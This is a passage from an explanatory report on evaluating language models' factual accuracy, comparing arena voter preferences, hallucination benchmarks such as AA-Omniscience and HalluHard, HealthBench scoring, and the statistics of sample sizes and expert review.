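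Other differences between the platforms could explain part of the contrast. SciArena gives both models the same 30 passages and papers' abstracts and removes formatting such as bold text, which leaves fewer superficial differences to influence a vote. The questions also differ, and a researcher asking about the literature has more reason to open a source than someone looking for a restaurant. Language models labelled the citations on both platforms, and Miroyan and colleagues had only about 800 conversations labelled. A citation can also support a false claim, so none of these coefficients measures factual accuracy directly.

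Researchers don't always reward more citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes with more detailed controls. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while a wider variety of sources raised the chance of winning by 1.8 points. Length had no significant effect. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that on a different platform, ScienceArena, the number of citations had an almost decisive effect on votes about literature reviews. The task may explain the difference, because a literature review with five references is clearly incomplete.

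Zhao and colleagues also had experts judge some pairs again at least two weeks later, which the studies of open questions described earlier did not do. The experts repeated their own choice 94% of the time but matched a second expert only 82% of the time. The gap suggests that much of their disagreement came from different standards rather than random slips.

### Length and bold text

Voters on most platforms prefer longer answers. In a small arena described in *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. It won 57% when the two answers were close in length and 81% when one was almost seven times as long as the other. Longer answers may contain more useful information, so this preference alone doesn't show that voters are easily fooled. In Search Arena, length affected votes about half as much when people wanted to look up a fact.

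Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied the finer details of presentation in 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government platform. They reconstructed each answer as it appeared when the person voted, and estimated how its features were related to winning after accounting for which model wrote it. These results come from a model that includes all the features together:

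| One standard deviation more of | Change in the odds of winning | Chance of beating an equal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |

Each effect on a single vote is small, but a model that uses bold text in every answer benefits every time. When the researchers adjusted the ranking for all the features they measured, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. Adjusting only for formatting moved Mistral Large from third to 24th.

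The link between bold text and winning varied by subject. Before the researchers accounted for length and vocabulary, more bold text was associated with 22% higher odds of winning overall, 36% in health, 44% in law and 64% in politics and government. Arena found the lowest accuracy in law and government. This is only weak evidence for the worrying possibility that formatting has the most influence where answers are least reliable, because the two platforms have different users and models, and the estimates for individual subjects are too uncertain to rank with confidence.

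Zilinskas and colleagues didn't measure factual accuracy, so they can't say whether the adjusted ranking is better. A good model may use bold text to highlight the most important part of a good answer, and the adjustment then removes some real quality. Overall, the adjusted rankings did not match tests of models' abilities more closely than the unadjusted ones did. Bold text mattered much less when people had continued the conversation before voting (3% higher odds, compared with 16% after a single question). Perhaps they were reading more closely, but they chose to continue, so they may have differed from other voters from the start.

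Zilinskas and colleagues suggest an experiment that changes an answer's presentation while keeping its content the same. This would show whether bold text wins votes by itself, but not whether voters notice false claims.

### Missing an error or accepting it

A person who votes for an answer with a false claim may have missed the error, or may have noticed it and still preferred the answer, perhaps because it was more detailed or easier to follow. If voters are missing errors, a leaderboard could bring its preference ranking closer to the error count by showing them a fact check before they vote. This wouldn't work if voters knowingly accept errors in exchange for other qualities.

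Experiments on trust give some support to the first explanation. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had 477 people try a health chatbot that gave false information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Some participants also saw a warning icon, an optional button to check the answer or a button they had to click. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button, which suggests that many of the others hadn't recognised the error.

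However, some of those people chose to click and may have been more sceptical to begin with. Nearly half of the participants who had the option used it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) likewise found in *The Decision to Verify* that some users always check a chatbot's answers and others never do, and that people keep relying on wrong answers even when they have tools for checking them.

Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared a fluent chatbot that gave incorrect information with a curt one that gave correct answers. Users rated the two equally highly, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. The tie could mean that users noticed some errors but fluency made up for them, or that neither fluency nor accuracy made much difference. If users had liked fluency and noticed no errors, they should have rated the fluent chatbot higher. Ratings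 of a fluent, correct chatbot and a curt, incorrect one would help decide between the two explanations.

Voters seem to notice something related to accuracy. Miroyan and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in Text Arena, one with web search and one without, and hid the citations. Neither version clearly won across all 544 votes, but people preferred the one with search when they wanted to look up a fact (p = 0.012). The researchers attribute this to the precise dates, names and figures that web search provides. Voters may have favored precise answers without knowing whether the details were right.

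Experts' votes also leave it unclear whether preferred answers are more accurate. Specialists are better able to spot errors, but they miss many when they read quickly. In Cecil and Freedman's study, for example, a single first reviewer caught only 21% of the errors in medical answers. When clinicians ranked eight models at the National Library of Medicine with a reference answer in front of them, the models with fewer errors ranked higher, though the error counts and the rankings probably shared data.

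An experiment could separate the explanations by telling only some voters about the errors. Researchers would start with pairs of answers that specialists had already checked, where the more detailed answer contains a false claim and the shorter one doesn't. Half the voters, chosen at random, would see the false claim marked with a short explanation. The others would see the answers as usual. Two possible results, with invented numbers, are:

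| | Votes for the answer with the error, unmarked | Votes for it, marked |
|---|---|---|
| Most voters had missed the error | 60% | 30% |
| Most voters accept the error | 60% | 57% |

Voters might dislike a marked answer even if the marked error is harmless, so a third group should see marks on trivial errors, such as a misspelled name. The pairs should also include errors of different severity, since a voter may accept a minor error but not a dangerous one. If specialists and members of the public both judged every pair, the results would show whether specialists vote differently because they notice more errors or because they mind them more.

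The evidence so far suggests that both explanations are partly true. Missed errors probably matter more among the public, since irrelevant citations help an answer in Search Arena almost as much as good ones. A preference for detail may play a larger part among clinicians and researchers, but nobody has yet compared their votes with an expert count of the errors in the same answers.

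## Benchmark scores compared with error rates

Arena found only a weak link between its voters' preferences and the accuracy of models' claims. Benchmark scores are a better guide to accuracy, at least for models that differ widely in ability. But many benchmarks count only right answers, so their scores may not show how often a model is wrong.

### Accuracy across 106 models

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* compares benchmark scores with the accuracy of more than 250,000 answers from Arena conversations in 2024 and 2025. A language model, GLM 5.2, rated the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 10. Each model's benchmark score was its average on seven tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding, compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Across 106 models, benchmark scores and mean accuracy had a correlation of 0.66.

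If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.66 means that the model with the higher benchmark score is more accurate in about 73% of pairs. Benchmark scores in this study had a standard deviation of 14 points, so a model with a 30-point lead would be more accurate about 91% of the time, but a model with a five-point lead only about 59% of the time. A hospital choosing between two leading models is more likely to see a gap near five points than one near 30.

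How closely benchmark scores track accuracy also depends on the benchmark. Across the 73 models that both indices cover, the Epoch Capabilities Index, another measure of general ability, explained 70% of the variation in mean accuracy, while the Artificial Analysis index explained 58%.

A model's rank predicts the accuracy of a single answer even less well, so patients still have to check answers from top-ranked models. Differences between models account for only 9% of the variance in accuracy scores, and the rest is between answers from the same model. Among the 20 models with the most answers, mean accuracy ranged from 6.5 to 8.8, a gap smaller than the typical standard deviation of one model's scores, which is about 2.9.

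The choice of model can still matter even if it explains little of the variance in whether an answer is right. Suppose one model answers 20% of questions wrongly and another 10%, and each handles half the questions. The choice of model explains only 2% of the variance, yet giving all the questions to the better model would halve the errors on those its rival had handled, which adds up over thousands of answers. Whether a given answer is right depends mostly on the question, and the models on Arena answered different questions.

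Some correlation is expected because the accuracy scores and the benchmarks test some of the same skills. About a fifth of the prompts concerned coding or mathematics, which the benchmarks also test, and a perfect accuracy score requires that any code in the answer would run. The accuracy scores are also GLM's judgements of whole answers, not counts of false claims. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored a sample, it agreed with GLM on whether accuracy was low, middling or high for 81% of answers (kappa 0.60). But it agreed with only 46% of GLM's middling ratings, which include many answers that are partly right and partly wrong.

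### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scores reward guessing, and OpenAI illustrates this with the example of a person's birthday. A model that doesn't know the date has a 1-in-365 chance of guessing it. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guessed would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong. On accuracy alone, it would rank above a model that always said it didn't know.

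If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *k* / (1 + *k*). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a one-point penalty, the model should guess only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a three-point penalty, only if it is more than 75% sure. In the earlier SimpleQA example, a one-point penalty was enough to put the cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini, which almost always guessed.

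OpenAI argues that adding a few hallucination tests will have little effect while hundreds of ordinary benchmarks reward guessing, so the main benchmarks need to change. But penalizing wrong answers may not be enough to make models decline questions. In *When AI models take the exam*, five models took final exams in four medical courses at a Spanish university, with marks deducted for wrong answers, and all five answered every question. Their mean scores were between 7.46 and 9.88 depending on the course, compared with 4.28 to 7.32 for the students. Answering everything may have been sensible, since a model that is usually right gains by declining only if it can tell which of its answers are doubtful.

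Knowing more about a subject can make it harder for a model to judge when to decline a question. OpenAI points out that a model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in the language, while one that knows a little has to work out how sure it is. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some invented and others real but obscure. Models were more likely to decline the questions about invented items and to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that even a little information about a real paper in the training data is enough to make a model guess.

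### Converting AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set out to measure both knowledge and the ability to recognise its limits. Their benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as health, law and software engineering. Its main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so declining costs nothing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, also reports a hallucination rate:

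hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator of the hallucination rate excludes questions the model got right, so a model that answered 96 out of 100 questions correctly and the other four wrongly would have a rate of 100%. Calculated from the SimpleQA figures, o4-mini's rate would be 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini's would be 33%.

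Multiplying the rate by the number of questions per 100 that the model did not get right gives the number of wrong answers per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the first two rows below in September, and the others come from its current page:

| Model | Right per 100 | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4 | 63.6% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2 | 72.6% | 24 |
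| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | About 57% | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | At most about 66 | 4% | 1 to 4 |

Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, but it gave only about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions. That rate was nine percentage points higher than Fable 5's, yet Fable 5.1 gave only about two more wrong answers per 100 questions, and two more right ones. The two models had the same net score.

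Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the current page and a net score of 67. These figures imply 12 wrong answers per 100 and a rate of about 57%. Its improvement over Fable 5.1 is hard to measure exactly because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. That change lowered most models' scores, so it is unlikely to explain the gain.

The two Gemini models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Neither is in the top three by net score, which all scored 64 or higher, so each Gemini model answered at most about 66 questions per 100 correctly. They therefore give between one and four wrong answers per 100. Fable 5.2 answers at least 13 more questions per 100 correctly than either Gemini model but makes roughly 8 to 11 more errors.

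Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If one of the Gemini models got 60 questions right (an assumed figure), it would get about 1.6 wrong. Fable 5.2 would then have 19 more right answers and about 10 more wrong ones. It would be the better choice if a wrong answer did less than 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer did good. A hospital would probably put the harm of a wrong drug dose higher than that.

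A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. The third-lowest rate on the current page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Artificial Analysis listed another, MiniCPM5-1B, first at 1% on an earlier version of the page. The rate can also rise as a model improves. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 scored seven points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when it was uncertain.

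Comparing these results with Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index can involve some double counting. Version 4.0 of the index included AA-Omniscience, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. A ranking by that version would partly agree with AA-Omniscience even if the other tests were unrelated to factual errors.

### HalluHard in law, medicine and coding

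A model can easily answer "I don't know" to a short question. Fan and colleagues tested longer answers, starting from 950 questions in law, medicine, coding and scientific research. A second model read each answer and asked two follow-up questions, and the model under test had to cite sources for its factual claims. GPT-5-mini then used web search to check up to five claims per answer. A claim counted as hallucinated if its source did not exist or did not support it. This includes true claims with the wrong source, which helps explain why some rates are so high.

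The coding rates measure something else, the share of whole answers with at least one invented package, import or function call:

| Model | Law | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| GLM-4.7 with reasoning | 67.7% | 90.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1% | 95.7% | 62.5% |
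| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that more capable models hallucinate less, and the overall pattern supports them. Averaged over the four fields, the hallucination rate falls from 85% for GPT-5-nano to 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for GPT-5, and from 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus. They say the rate consistently drops with model size in every field, but in medicine GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 have nearly the same rate (92.7% and 92.8%).

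The models also rank similarly across fields. For the 15 versions tested without search, Spearman's ρ calculated from the published rates is 0.88 between law and medicine, 0.86 between law and coding, and 0.72 between medicine and coding. Some of that agreement comes from including models as weak as GPT-5-nano, which ranks last or nearly last in every field. DeepSeek's reasoning model is an exception, ranking seventh in medicine but last in coding.

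A general capability ranking from early 2026 matches part of this order. On GDPval-AA, which tests models on producing documents and spreadsheets, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* puts GPT-5.2 first with a rating of 1428, Claude Opus 4.5 second with 1399 and GLM-4.7 well behind with 1185. Without search, the three models come in the same order on HalluHard in law and medicine, but in coding Opus 4.5 makes fewer errors than GPT-5.2.

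Web search reverses the order of the top two models in both medicine and coding. With search, Opus 4.5 has far fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.2 in medicine, while GPT-5.2 has fewer faulty answers in coding. Their rates in law are close. A ranking of models without search could therefore mislead a hospital that plans to use them with search. Opus 4.5 with search also did much better on research questions, and Fan and colleagues think the kind of source may be responsible. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, often available mainly as PDFs that the models could not open. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopaedic pages, which may have made its claims easier to support without making them more useful.

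The amount of reasoning also affects some models' error rates. GPT-5.2's error rate in law falls from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the high setting, while Opus 4.5's stays near 45% at every setting. So GPT-5.2 is either slightly worse or much better than Opus 4.5, depending on a setting the user may never see. GPT-5.2 ranked first on GDPval-AA at a higher reasoning setting than any that Fan and colleagues tested in law.

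The type of test can greatly affect a model's ranking, as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5. Its hallucination rate of 25% was among the lowest that Artificial Analysis reported on an early-2026 version of AA-Omniscience, but its average rate on HalluHard was the third highest of the 17 model versions tested. This is probably because AA-Omniscience rewards a model for declining a short question, while HalluHard requires a detailed answer with citations. Fan and colleagues also found much more abstention on their own short questions than in long answers.

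The evidence for the automatic checker is thin in the fields that matter most here. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours labelling some 120 claims from ten answers, all about scientific research. The checker agreed with their joint labels on 97% of the claims when judging whether the source was right, and on 88% when judging whether the source supported the claim. Nobody measured its accuracy on the medical and legal claims. In law, the checker can separate Opus 4.5 from Haiku 4.5, but disagreement on about one claim in eight is too high to separate Opus 4.5 from Gemini 3 Pro.

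### HealthBench and the effect of length

In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians supplied the grading criteria, and a language model decides which criteria each answer meets. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark as 5,000 conversations with criteria developed by 262 physicians in 26 specialties. The criteria award points for what a good answer should include and deduct points for what it should not.

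An invented set of criteria for the earlier question about metformin might be:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Names nausea and diarrhoea as common side effects | +5 |
| Mentions that long-term use can lower vitamin B12 | +4 |
| Warns people with severe kidney disease not to take it | +8 |
| Claims that metformin alone often causes low blood sugar | −6 |

The maximum is 17 points. The original metformin answer would earn 5 + 4 − 6 = 3 points, or 18%. With the kidney warning added and the false claim left in, it would score 65%. A short answer that mentioned only nausea and diarrhoea would score 29%, even though it contained no errors. These scores may be reasonable judgements of usefulness, since the kidney warning is important, but they do not measure how many false claims an answer contains. The unsupported claim about eating breakfast would not lower the score, because no criterion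 mentions it.

OpenAI's length adjustment makes it harder for a company to raise its score just by making its model wordier, which would also leave more room for errors. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On the main version of HealthBench, every additional 500 characters costs 2.99 points, and every 500 fewer adds the same amount:

| Model | Unadjusted score | Mean length | Adjusted score |
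|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1 | 1,514 characters | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 | 1,922 characters | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.7 | 1,567 characters | 53.3 |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 Instant from slightly ahead of Luna to nearly two points behind. It also accounts for about two-thirds of Sol's reported 3.6-point gain over GPT-5.5 Instant. It makes hardly any difference on HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, where Sol gains 15.9 points without it and 15.6 with it.

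OpenAI estimated the size of the penalty by running several of its own models at different levels of wordiness. Models from other companies may pad their answers in other ways, so the same penalty could be too harsh or too lenient for them. The adjustment reduces the benefit of padding, but it doesn't distinguish a long answer full of mistakes from a long accurate one. Luna's unadjusted score was no better than its predecessor's, but its factual error rate was over 60% lower on OpenAI's separate set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

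### Medical exams and medical practice

Medical exams are the benchmarks a hospital is most likely to recognise. Gong and colleagues reviewed 39 clinical benchmarks published up to August 2025 and classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mix of both. Leading models answered 84% to 90% of questions correctly on tests modelled on the US licensing exam, but scored 45% to 69% on tests of practice and 40% to 50% on assessments of safety. The researchers call exam scores "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness".

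The numbers support "insufficient" better than "misleading". The benchmarks used such different measures that the researchers could not pool the results, so the ranges cover different tests and models. For example, HealthBench's 60% is a share of rubric points, while the 45.8% on DiagnosisArena is a share of correct diagnoses. The remaining 40% and 54% are therefore not shares of false statements. The review also mentions a closer comparison, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written case descriptions to 62.7% when the model had to talk with a simulated patient.

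Lower scores in practice than on an exam don't by themselves show that the exam ranks models wrongly. If every model lost 20 points, their order would stay the same. The bigger problem for a buyer is that the leading models now score so high on exams that little separates them. A two-point lead on a licensing exam could come from a few ambiguous questions, and the exam doesn't test whether a model would invent a reference when explaining its answer.

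### Which scores carry information about false claims

Most of the error labels behind these comparisons were produced automatically rather than by experts. A language model rated the Arena answers, another checked the citations in HalluHard, and AA-Omniscience compares short answers with an answer key. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but they don't read each new model's answers. Benchmark scores can therefore be compared with automatic measures of error, but their relation to expert error counts remains largely untested.

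The most informative scores report wrong answers separately from abstentions. AA-Omniscience does this for facts recalled from memory, provided the reader converts its hallucination rate into wrong answers per 100 questions. For long answers with sources, HalluHard is closer to what a doctor or lawyer would read, though it measures whether the sources support the claims more than whether the claims are true. General capability indices can help rule out much weaker models, but they are of little use for judging which of two leading models makes fewer false claims. Exam accuracy is even less useful for this when the leading models all score about 90%.

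A hospital could use the published scores to draw up a shortlist, relying on results from models run with the same search and reasoning settings its staff will use. Its own clinicians would then need to check the shortlisted models' answers to the kinds of questions staff ask.

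## How many answers, reviewers and models a comparison needs

A hospital having clinicians check answers from a few shortlisted models has to decide how many answers to review and how many clinicians should review each one. A researcher testing whether error counts match leaderboards also has to decide how many models to include. Reviewing more answers gives a more precise estimate of each model's error rate, but it can't make up for having too few models to compare with the leaderboards.

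### What 15 answers can show

In the life cycle assessment study by Donaldson and colleagues, 168 reviews covered 11 models, or about 15 reviews each. Suppose reviewers flagged six of one model's 15 answers, or 40%. Another 15 answers from the same model could easily have received four flags or eight. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, using a method whose ranges contain the true rate in 95% of repeated studies. For six flags in 15, the interval is 20% to 64%.

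Those limits come from the Wilson formula. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of answers and *z* = 1.96, they are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Many papers use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 15% to 65% here. The difference matters more when errors are rare. If reviewers had flagged none of the 15 answers, the simple formula would give an interval of 0% to 0%, as if the model could never make a mistake, while Wilson's would give 0% to 20%.

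Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence interval formulas on simulated results with known true rates. With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval missed the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval calculated from the data and a starting assumption that every rate is equally likely. Either can be computed in a line or two of code.

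The flag rates in the life cycle study ranged from 25% to 62.5%, but this spread is no evidence that the models differ. If all 11 models had the same true rate of 37% and 15 reviews each, the highest and lowest rates would typically differ by about 40 percentage points by chance alone.

The tasks may not have been the same for every model either. Eleven models and 22 tasks make 242 combinations, so with 168 reviews, at least 74 had none. A model whose reviewers got easier tasks would look more accurate. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) warns about this problem and recommends testing models on the same items.

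### Telling a 10% error rate from 15%

The power of a study is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of answers needed per model is then about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / gap²

where *V* is the variance of the difference between the two models on a question. If one model makes errors in 10% of its answers and another in 15%, and they answer separate sets of questions, *V* is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.2175. The study needs about 680 answers per model.

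Asking both models the same questions reduces the number of answers needed, because models tend to fail on the same hard questions and that shared difficulty cancels out. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, *V* falls to 0.11 and the study needs about 350 answers per model. On average, both models would be wrong on 24 of the 350 questions, only the weaker model on 28 or 29, and only the stronger one on 11. Only the 40 or so questions that exactly one model gets wrong affect the difference between their error rates.

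The required number rises quickly as the gap shrinks:

| Error rates to tell apart | Separate questions | Same questions (correlation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 100 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 350 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 | 1,900 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question whenever two models answer the same questions, and calls the gain from this pairing "free". In Miller's example, detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, so the paper suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Scoring that many answers is easy to do automatically, but expert review would take 233 hours for each model at the 14 minutes per answer that specialists spent in *ExpertQA*.

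Having experts review 100 answers from each of eight models would cost about $55,000 at the consultants' rate mentioned earlier. That is enough answers to tell a 10% error rate from 20%, but not reliably from 15%. This assumes the researchers chose one pair of models to compare in advance. Eight models make 28 pairs, and even if all eight were equally accurate, one or two pairs would be expected to show a significant difference by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The simplest correction divides that threshold by 28, which doubles the number of answers needed to tell 10% from 15%, from 350 to about 700.

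### Claims from the same answer

Counting claims seems to offer a way around these numbers, since 100 answers with eight claims each provide 800 claims. But if a model misunderstands a question, several claims in its answer may be wrong together, so the eighth claim adds less information than the first. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of claims per answer and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same answer, not Spearman's ρ. With eight claims per answer and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.4, so the 800 claims carry as much information as about 333 independent ones. That number would be 800 if ρ were 0 and 100 if ρ were 1. For a claim-level rate of 10%, treating the claims as independent gives an interval of about 8% to 12%, while the correct one is closer to 7% to 13%.

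The loss can be much greater. In the earlier invented example for o3, where a fifth of the prompts produced most of the errors, ρ would be about 0.41, and 800 claims would give about as much information as just over 200 independent claims.

Miller measured the same effect on benchmarks that group their questions, using results from Anthropic's models. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 when Miller accounted for the grouping. Tripling the standard error cuts the information to a ninth, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

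Expert reviews usually use small samples of grouped claims. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples, even the formula Miller recommends for grouped questions gives intervals that are too narrow. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the grouping worked at every sample size.

Because of the design effect, experts could also save time by checking four randomly chosen claims per answer instead of all eight. With 100 answers, this gives 400 claims with a design effect of 1.6, equivalent to 250 independent claims. The experts would do half the checking and get three-quarters of the information, although they would still have to read each answer for context. This would not work for the answer-level rate, because the only error in an answer might be among the claims they skipped.

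### More reviewers or more answers

With enough money for 200 reviews, a hospital could have one clinician read each of 200 answers or two clinicians read each of 100. For estimating an error rate, the first plan is more precise. If *B* is the total number of reviews and *K* the number per answer, the variance of the estimated rate is

(K × variance between answers + variance between reviewers) / B

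which is smallest when *K* is 1. Say the reviewers mark errors in 10% of answers, and two reviewers' labels for the same answer have a correlation of 0.5. Single reviews of 200 answers give a margin of about ±4.2 percentage points, and double reviews of 100 give ±5.1.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that, in repeated studies simulated from existing ratings, rating each document in a set once ranked systems more consistently than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that Dorner and Hardt derived a similar result for large budgets, under particular assumptions about how two models compare.

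*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also supports using large panels. On a set of toxicity ratings, the best panel size rose from 9 to 20 when the researchers accounted for each rater's habits across items.

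The disagreement probably arises because the studies measure different things. People can reasonably differ about whether a comment is toxic, so a researcher may need many ratings per comment to learn what the public thinks. Whether a drug dose matches a guideline has one answer, so a second reviewer mostly catches the first reviewer's mistakes. Experts can also reasonably differ on some questions, such as whether therapy "may" help after a stroke, and a panel is more useful for those.

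A second reader also catches errors the first one misses, a benefit the variance formula leaves out. If each reviewer caught 21% of the errors, as in Cecil and Freedman's study, two working independently would catch 38% between them, nearly doubling the count. Reading more answers once each makes the estimate steadier but leaves it just as far below the true rate. A hospital can still use these low counts to rank its models if reviewers miss the same share of every model's errors, but it would underestimate how often its staff will meet an error.

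A reasonable compromise is to have one expert read most answers and a second expert independently read a random sample. Magesh and colleagues did something similar with 48 answers about law, and the labels matched on 85.4% of them. The Wilson interval is 73% to 93%, so 48 answers give only a rough estimate of agreement.

How answers are assigned to reviewers matters as much as the number of reviewers. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation* found that giving separate groups of raters their own batches of items added variance, which raised the budget needed for a significant result. If each clinician reviews every model's answer to a question, a strict clinician raises all the models' error rates together. Each clinician should see the answers in random order, without the models' names.

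### How noisy error rates weaken a correlation

When researchers compare error rates with votes or benchmark scores, random noise in either measure makes the two look less related than they are. The usual formula for this, called attenuation, is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the share of the measured differences between models that is real rather than noise. It differs from kappa, which measures agreement on individual items. Reviewers who often disagree about individual answers can still produce a reliable error rate for a model if they read enough answers.

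Suppose the true error rates of a group of models average 10% and have a standard deviation of four percentage points. With 100 answers per model, sampling noise has a standard deviation of three points, so reliability is 4² / (4² + 3²), or 0.64. If the error rates really have a correlation of 0.8 with vote scores (ignoring the minus sign), and the votes contain no noise, studies of different sizes would find roughly:

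| Answers per model | Noise in each error rate | Reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 points | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 3 points | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 1.5 points | 0.88 | 0.75 |

If the vote scores also had a reliability of 0.8, the correlation in the middle row would fall to 0.57. Closely matched models are even harder to compare. If their true error rates had a standard deviation of one percentage point, 100 answers per model would give a reliability of only 0.1, and a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.25. A weak correlation among leading models may therefore mean only that reviewers read too few answers.

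Dividing an observed correlation by the square root in the formula gives an estimate of the true correlation. But this also magnifies the uncertainty, and it assumes that the noise in the two measures is unrelated. When the same reviewers supply both the error counts and the quality ratings, as probably happened in the clinicians' study by Colelough and colleagues, their mistakes can make the correlation look stronger instead of weaker.

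### Adding automatic labels to expert ones

Using an automatic checker can reduce the number of expert reviews needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes having the checker label every answer and experts review a random subset, then using the expert reviews to correct the checker's count. In a simple version, suppose the checker flags factual errors in 20% of 2,000 answers. Among the 100 answers that experts also review, the checker flags 22 and the experts flag 15. The checker overcounts by 7 percentage points in that sample, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 13%.

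This works even with a poor checker, because the experts' subset is random and reveals the checker's average bias. A poor checker simply saves less work. How much it saves depends on R², which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well its ratings predict the experts'. If *n\** is the number of expert reviews a study would need without a checker, *N* the number of automatic reviews and *n* the number of expert ones, Kim's formula for an average simplifies to

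1/n\* = R²/N + (1 − R²)/n

For a study that would otherwise need 200 expert reviews, an R² of 0.70 gives:

| Automatic reviews | Expert reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 93 |
| 2,000 | 65 |
| Unlimited | 60 |

The last row is a floor of *n\**(1 − R²), which no amount of automatic labelling can lower.

An R² of 0.70 is hard to reach when errors are rare. Based on the estimates in the cardiology audit by Masimov and colleagues, their checker's R² was only about 0.16. A checker with that R² could reduce the number of expert labels needed from 200 to 168 at best.

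Researchers have to estimate R² from a pilot study before they can use the formula, and Kim warns that an overestimate will leave them with too few expert reviews. If a pilot suggests 0.70 but the true value is 0.50, a study with 65 expert reviews and 2,000 automatic ones is as precise as 126 expert reviews, rather than the expected 200. An error that large is quite possible, because a pilot of 30 answers that finds an R² of 0.70 is compatible with true values from about 0.47 to 0.85, even if the ratings follow a bell curve. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

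The method also treats the experts as correct, so it can't correct for errors they miss. The experts need to review a random subset of every model's answers, as they would to audit the checker. For a paired comparison, they should review every model's answer to each question they sample.

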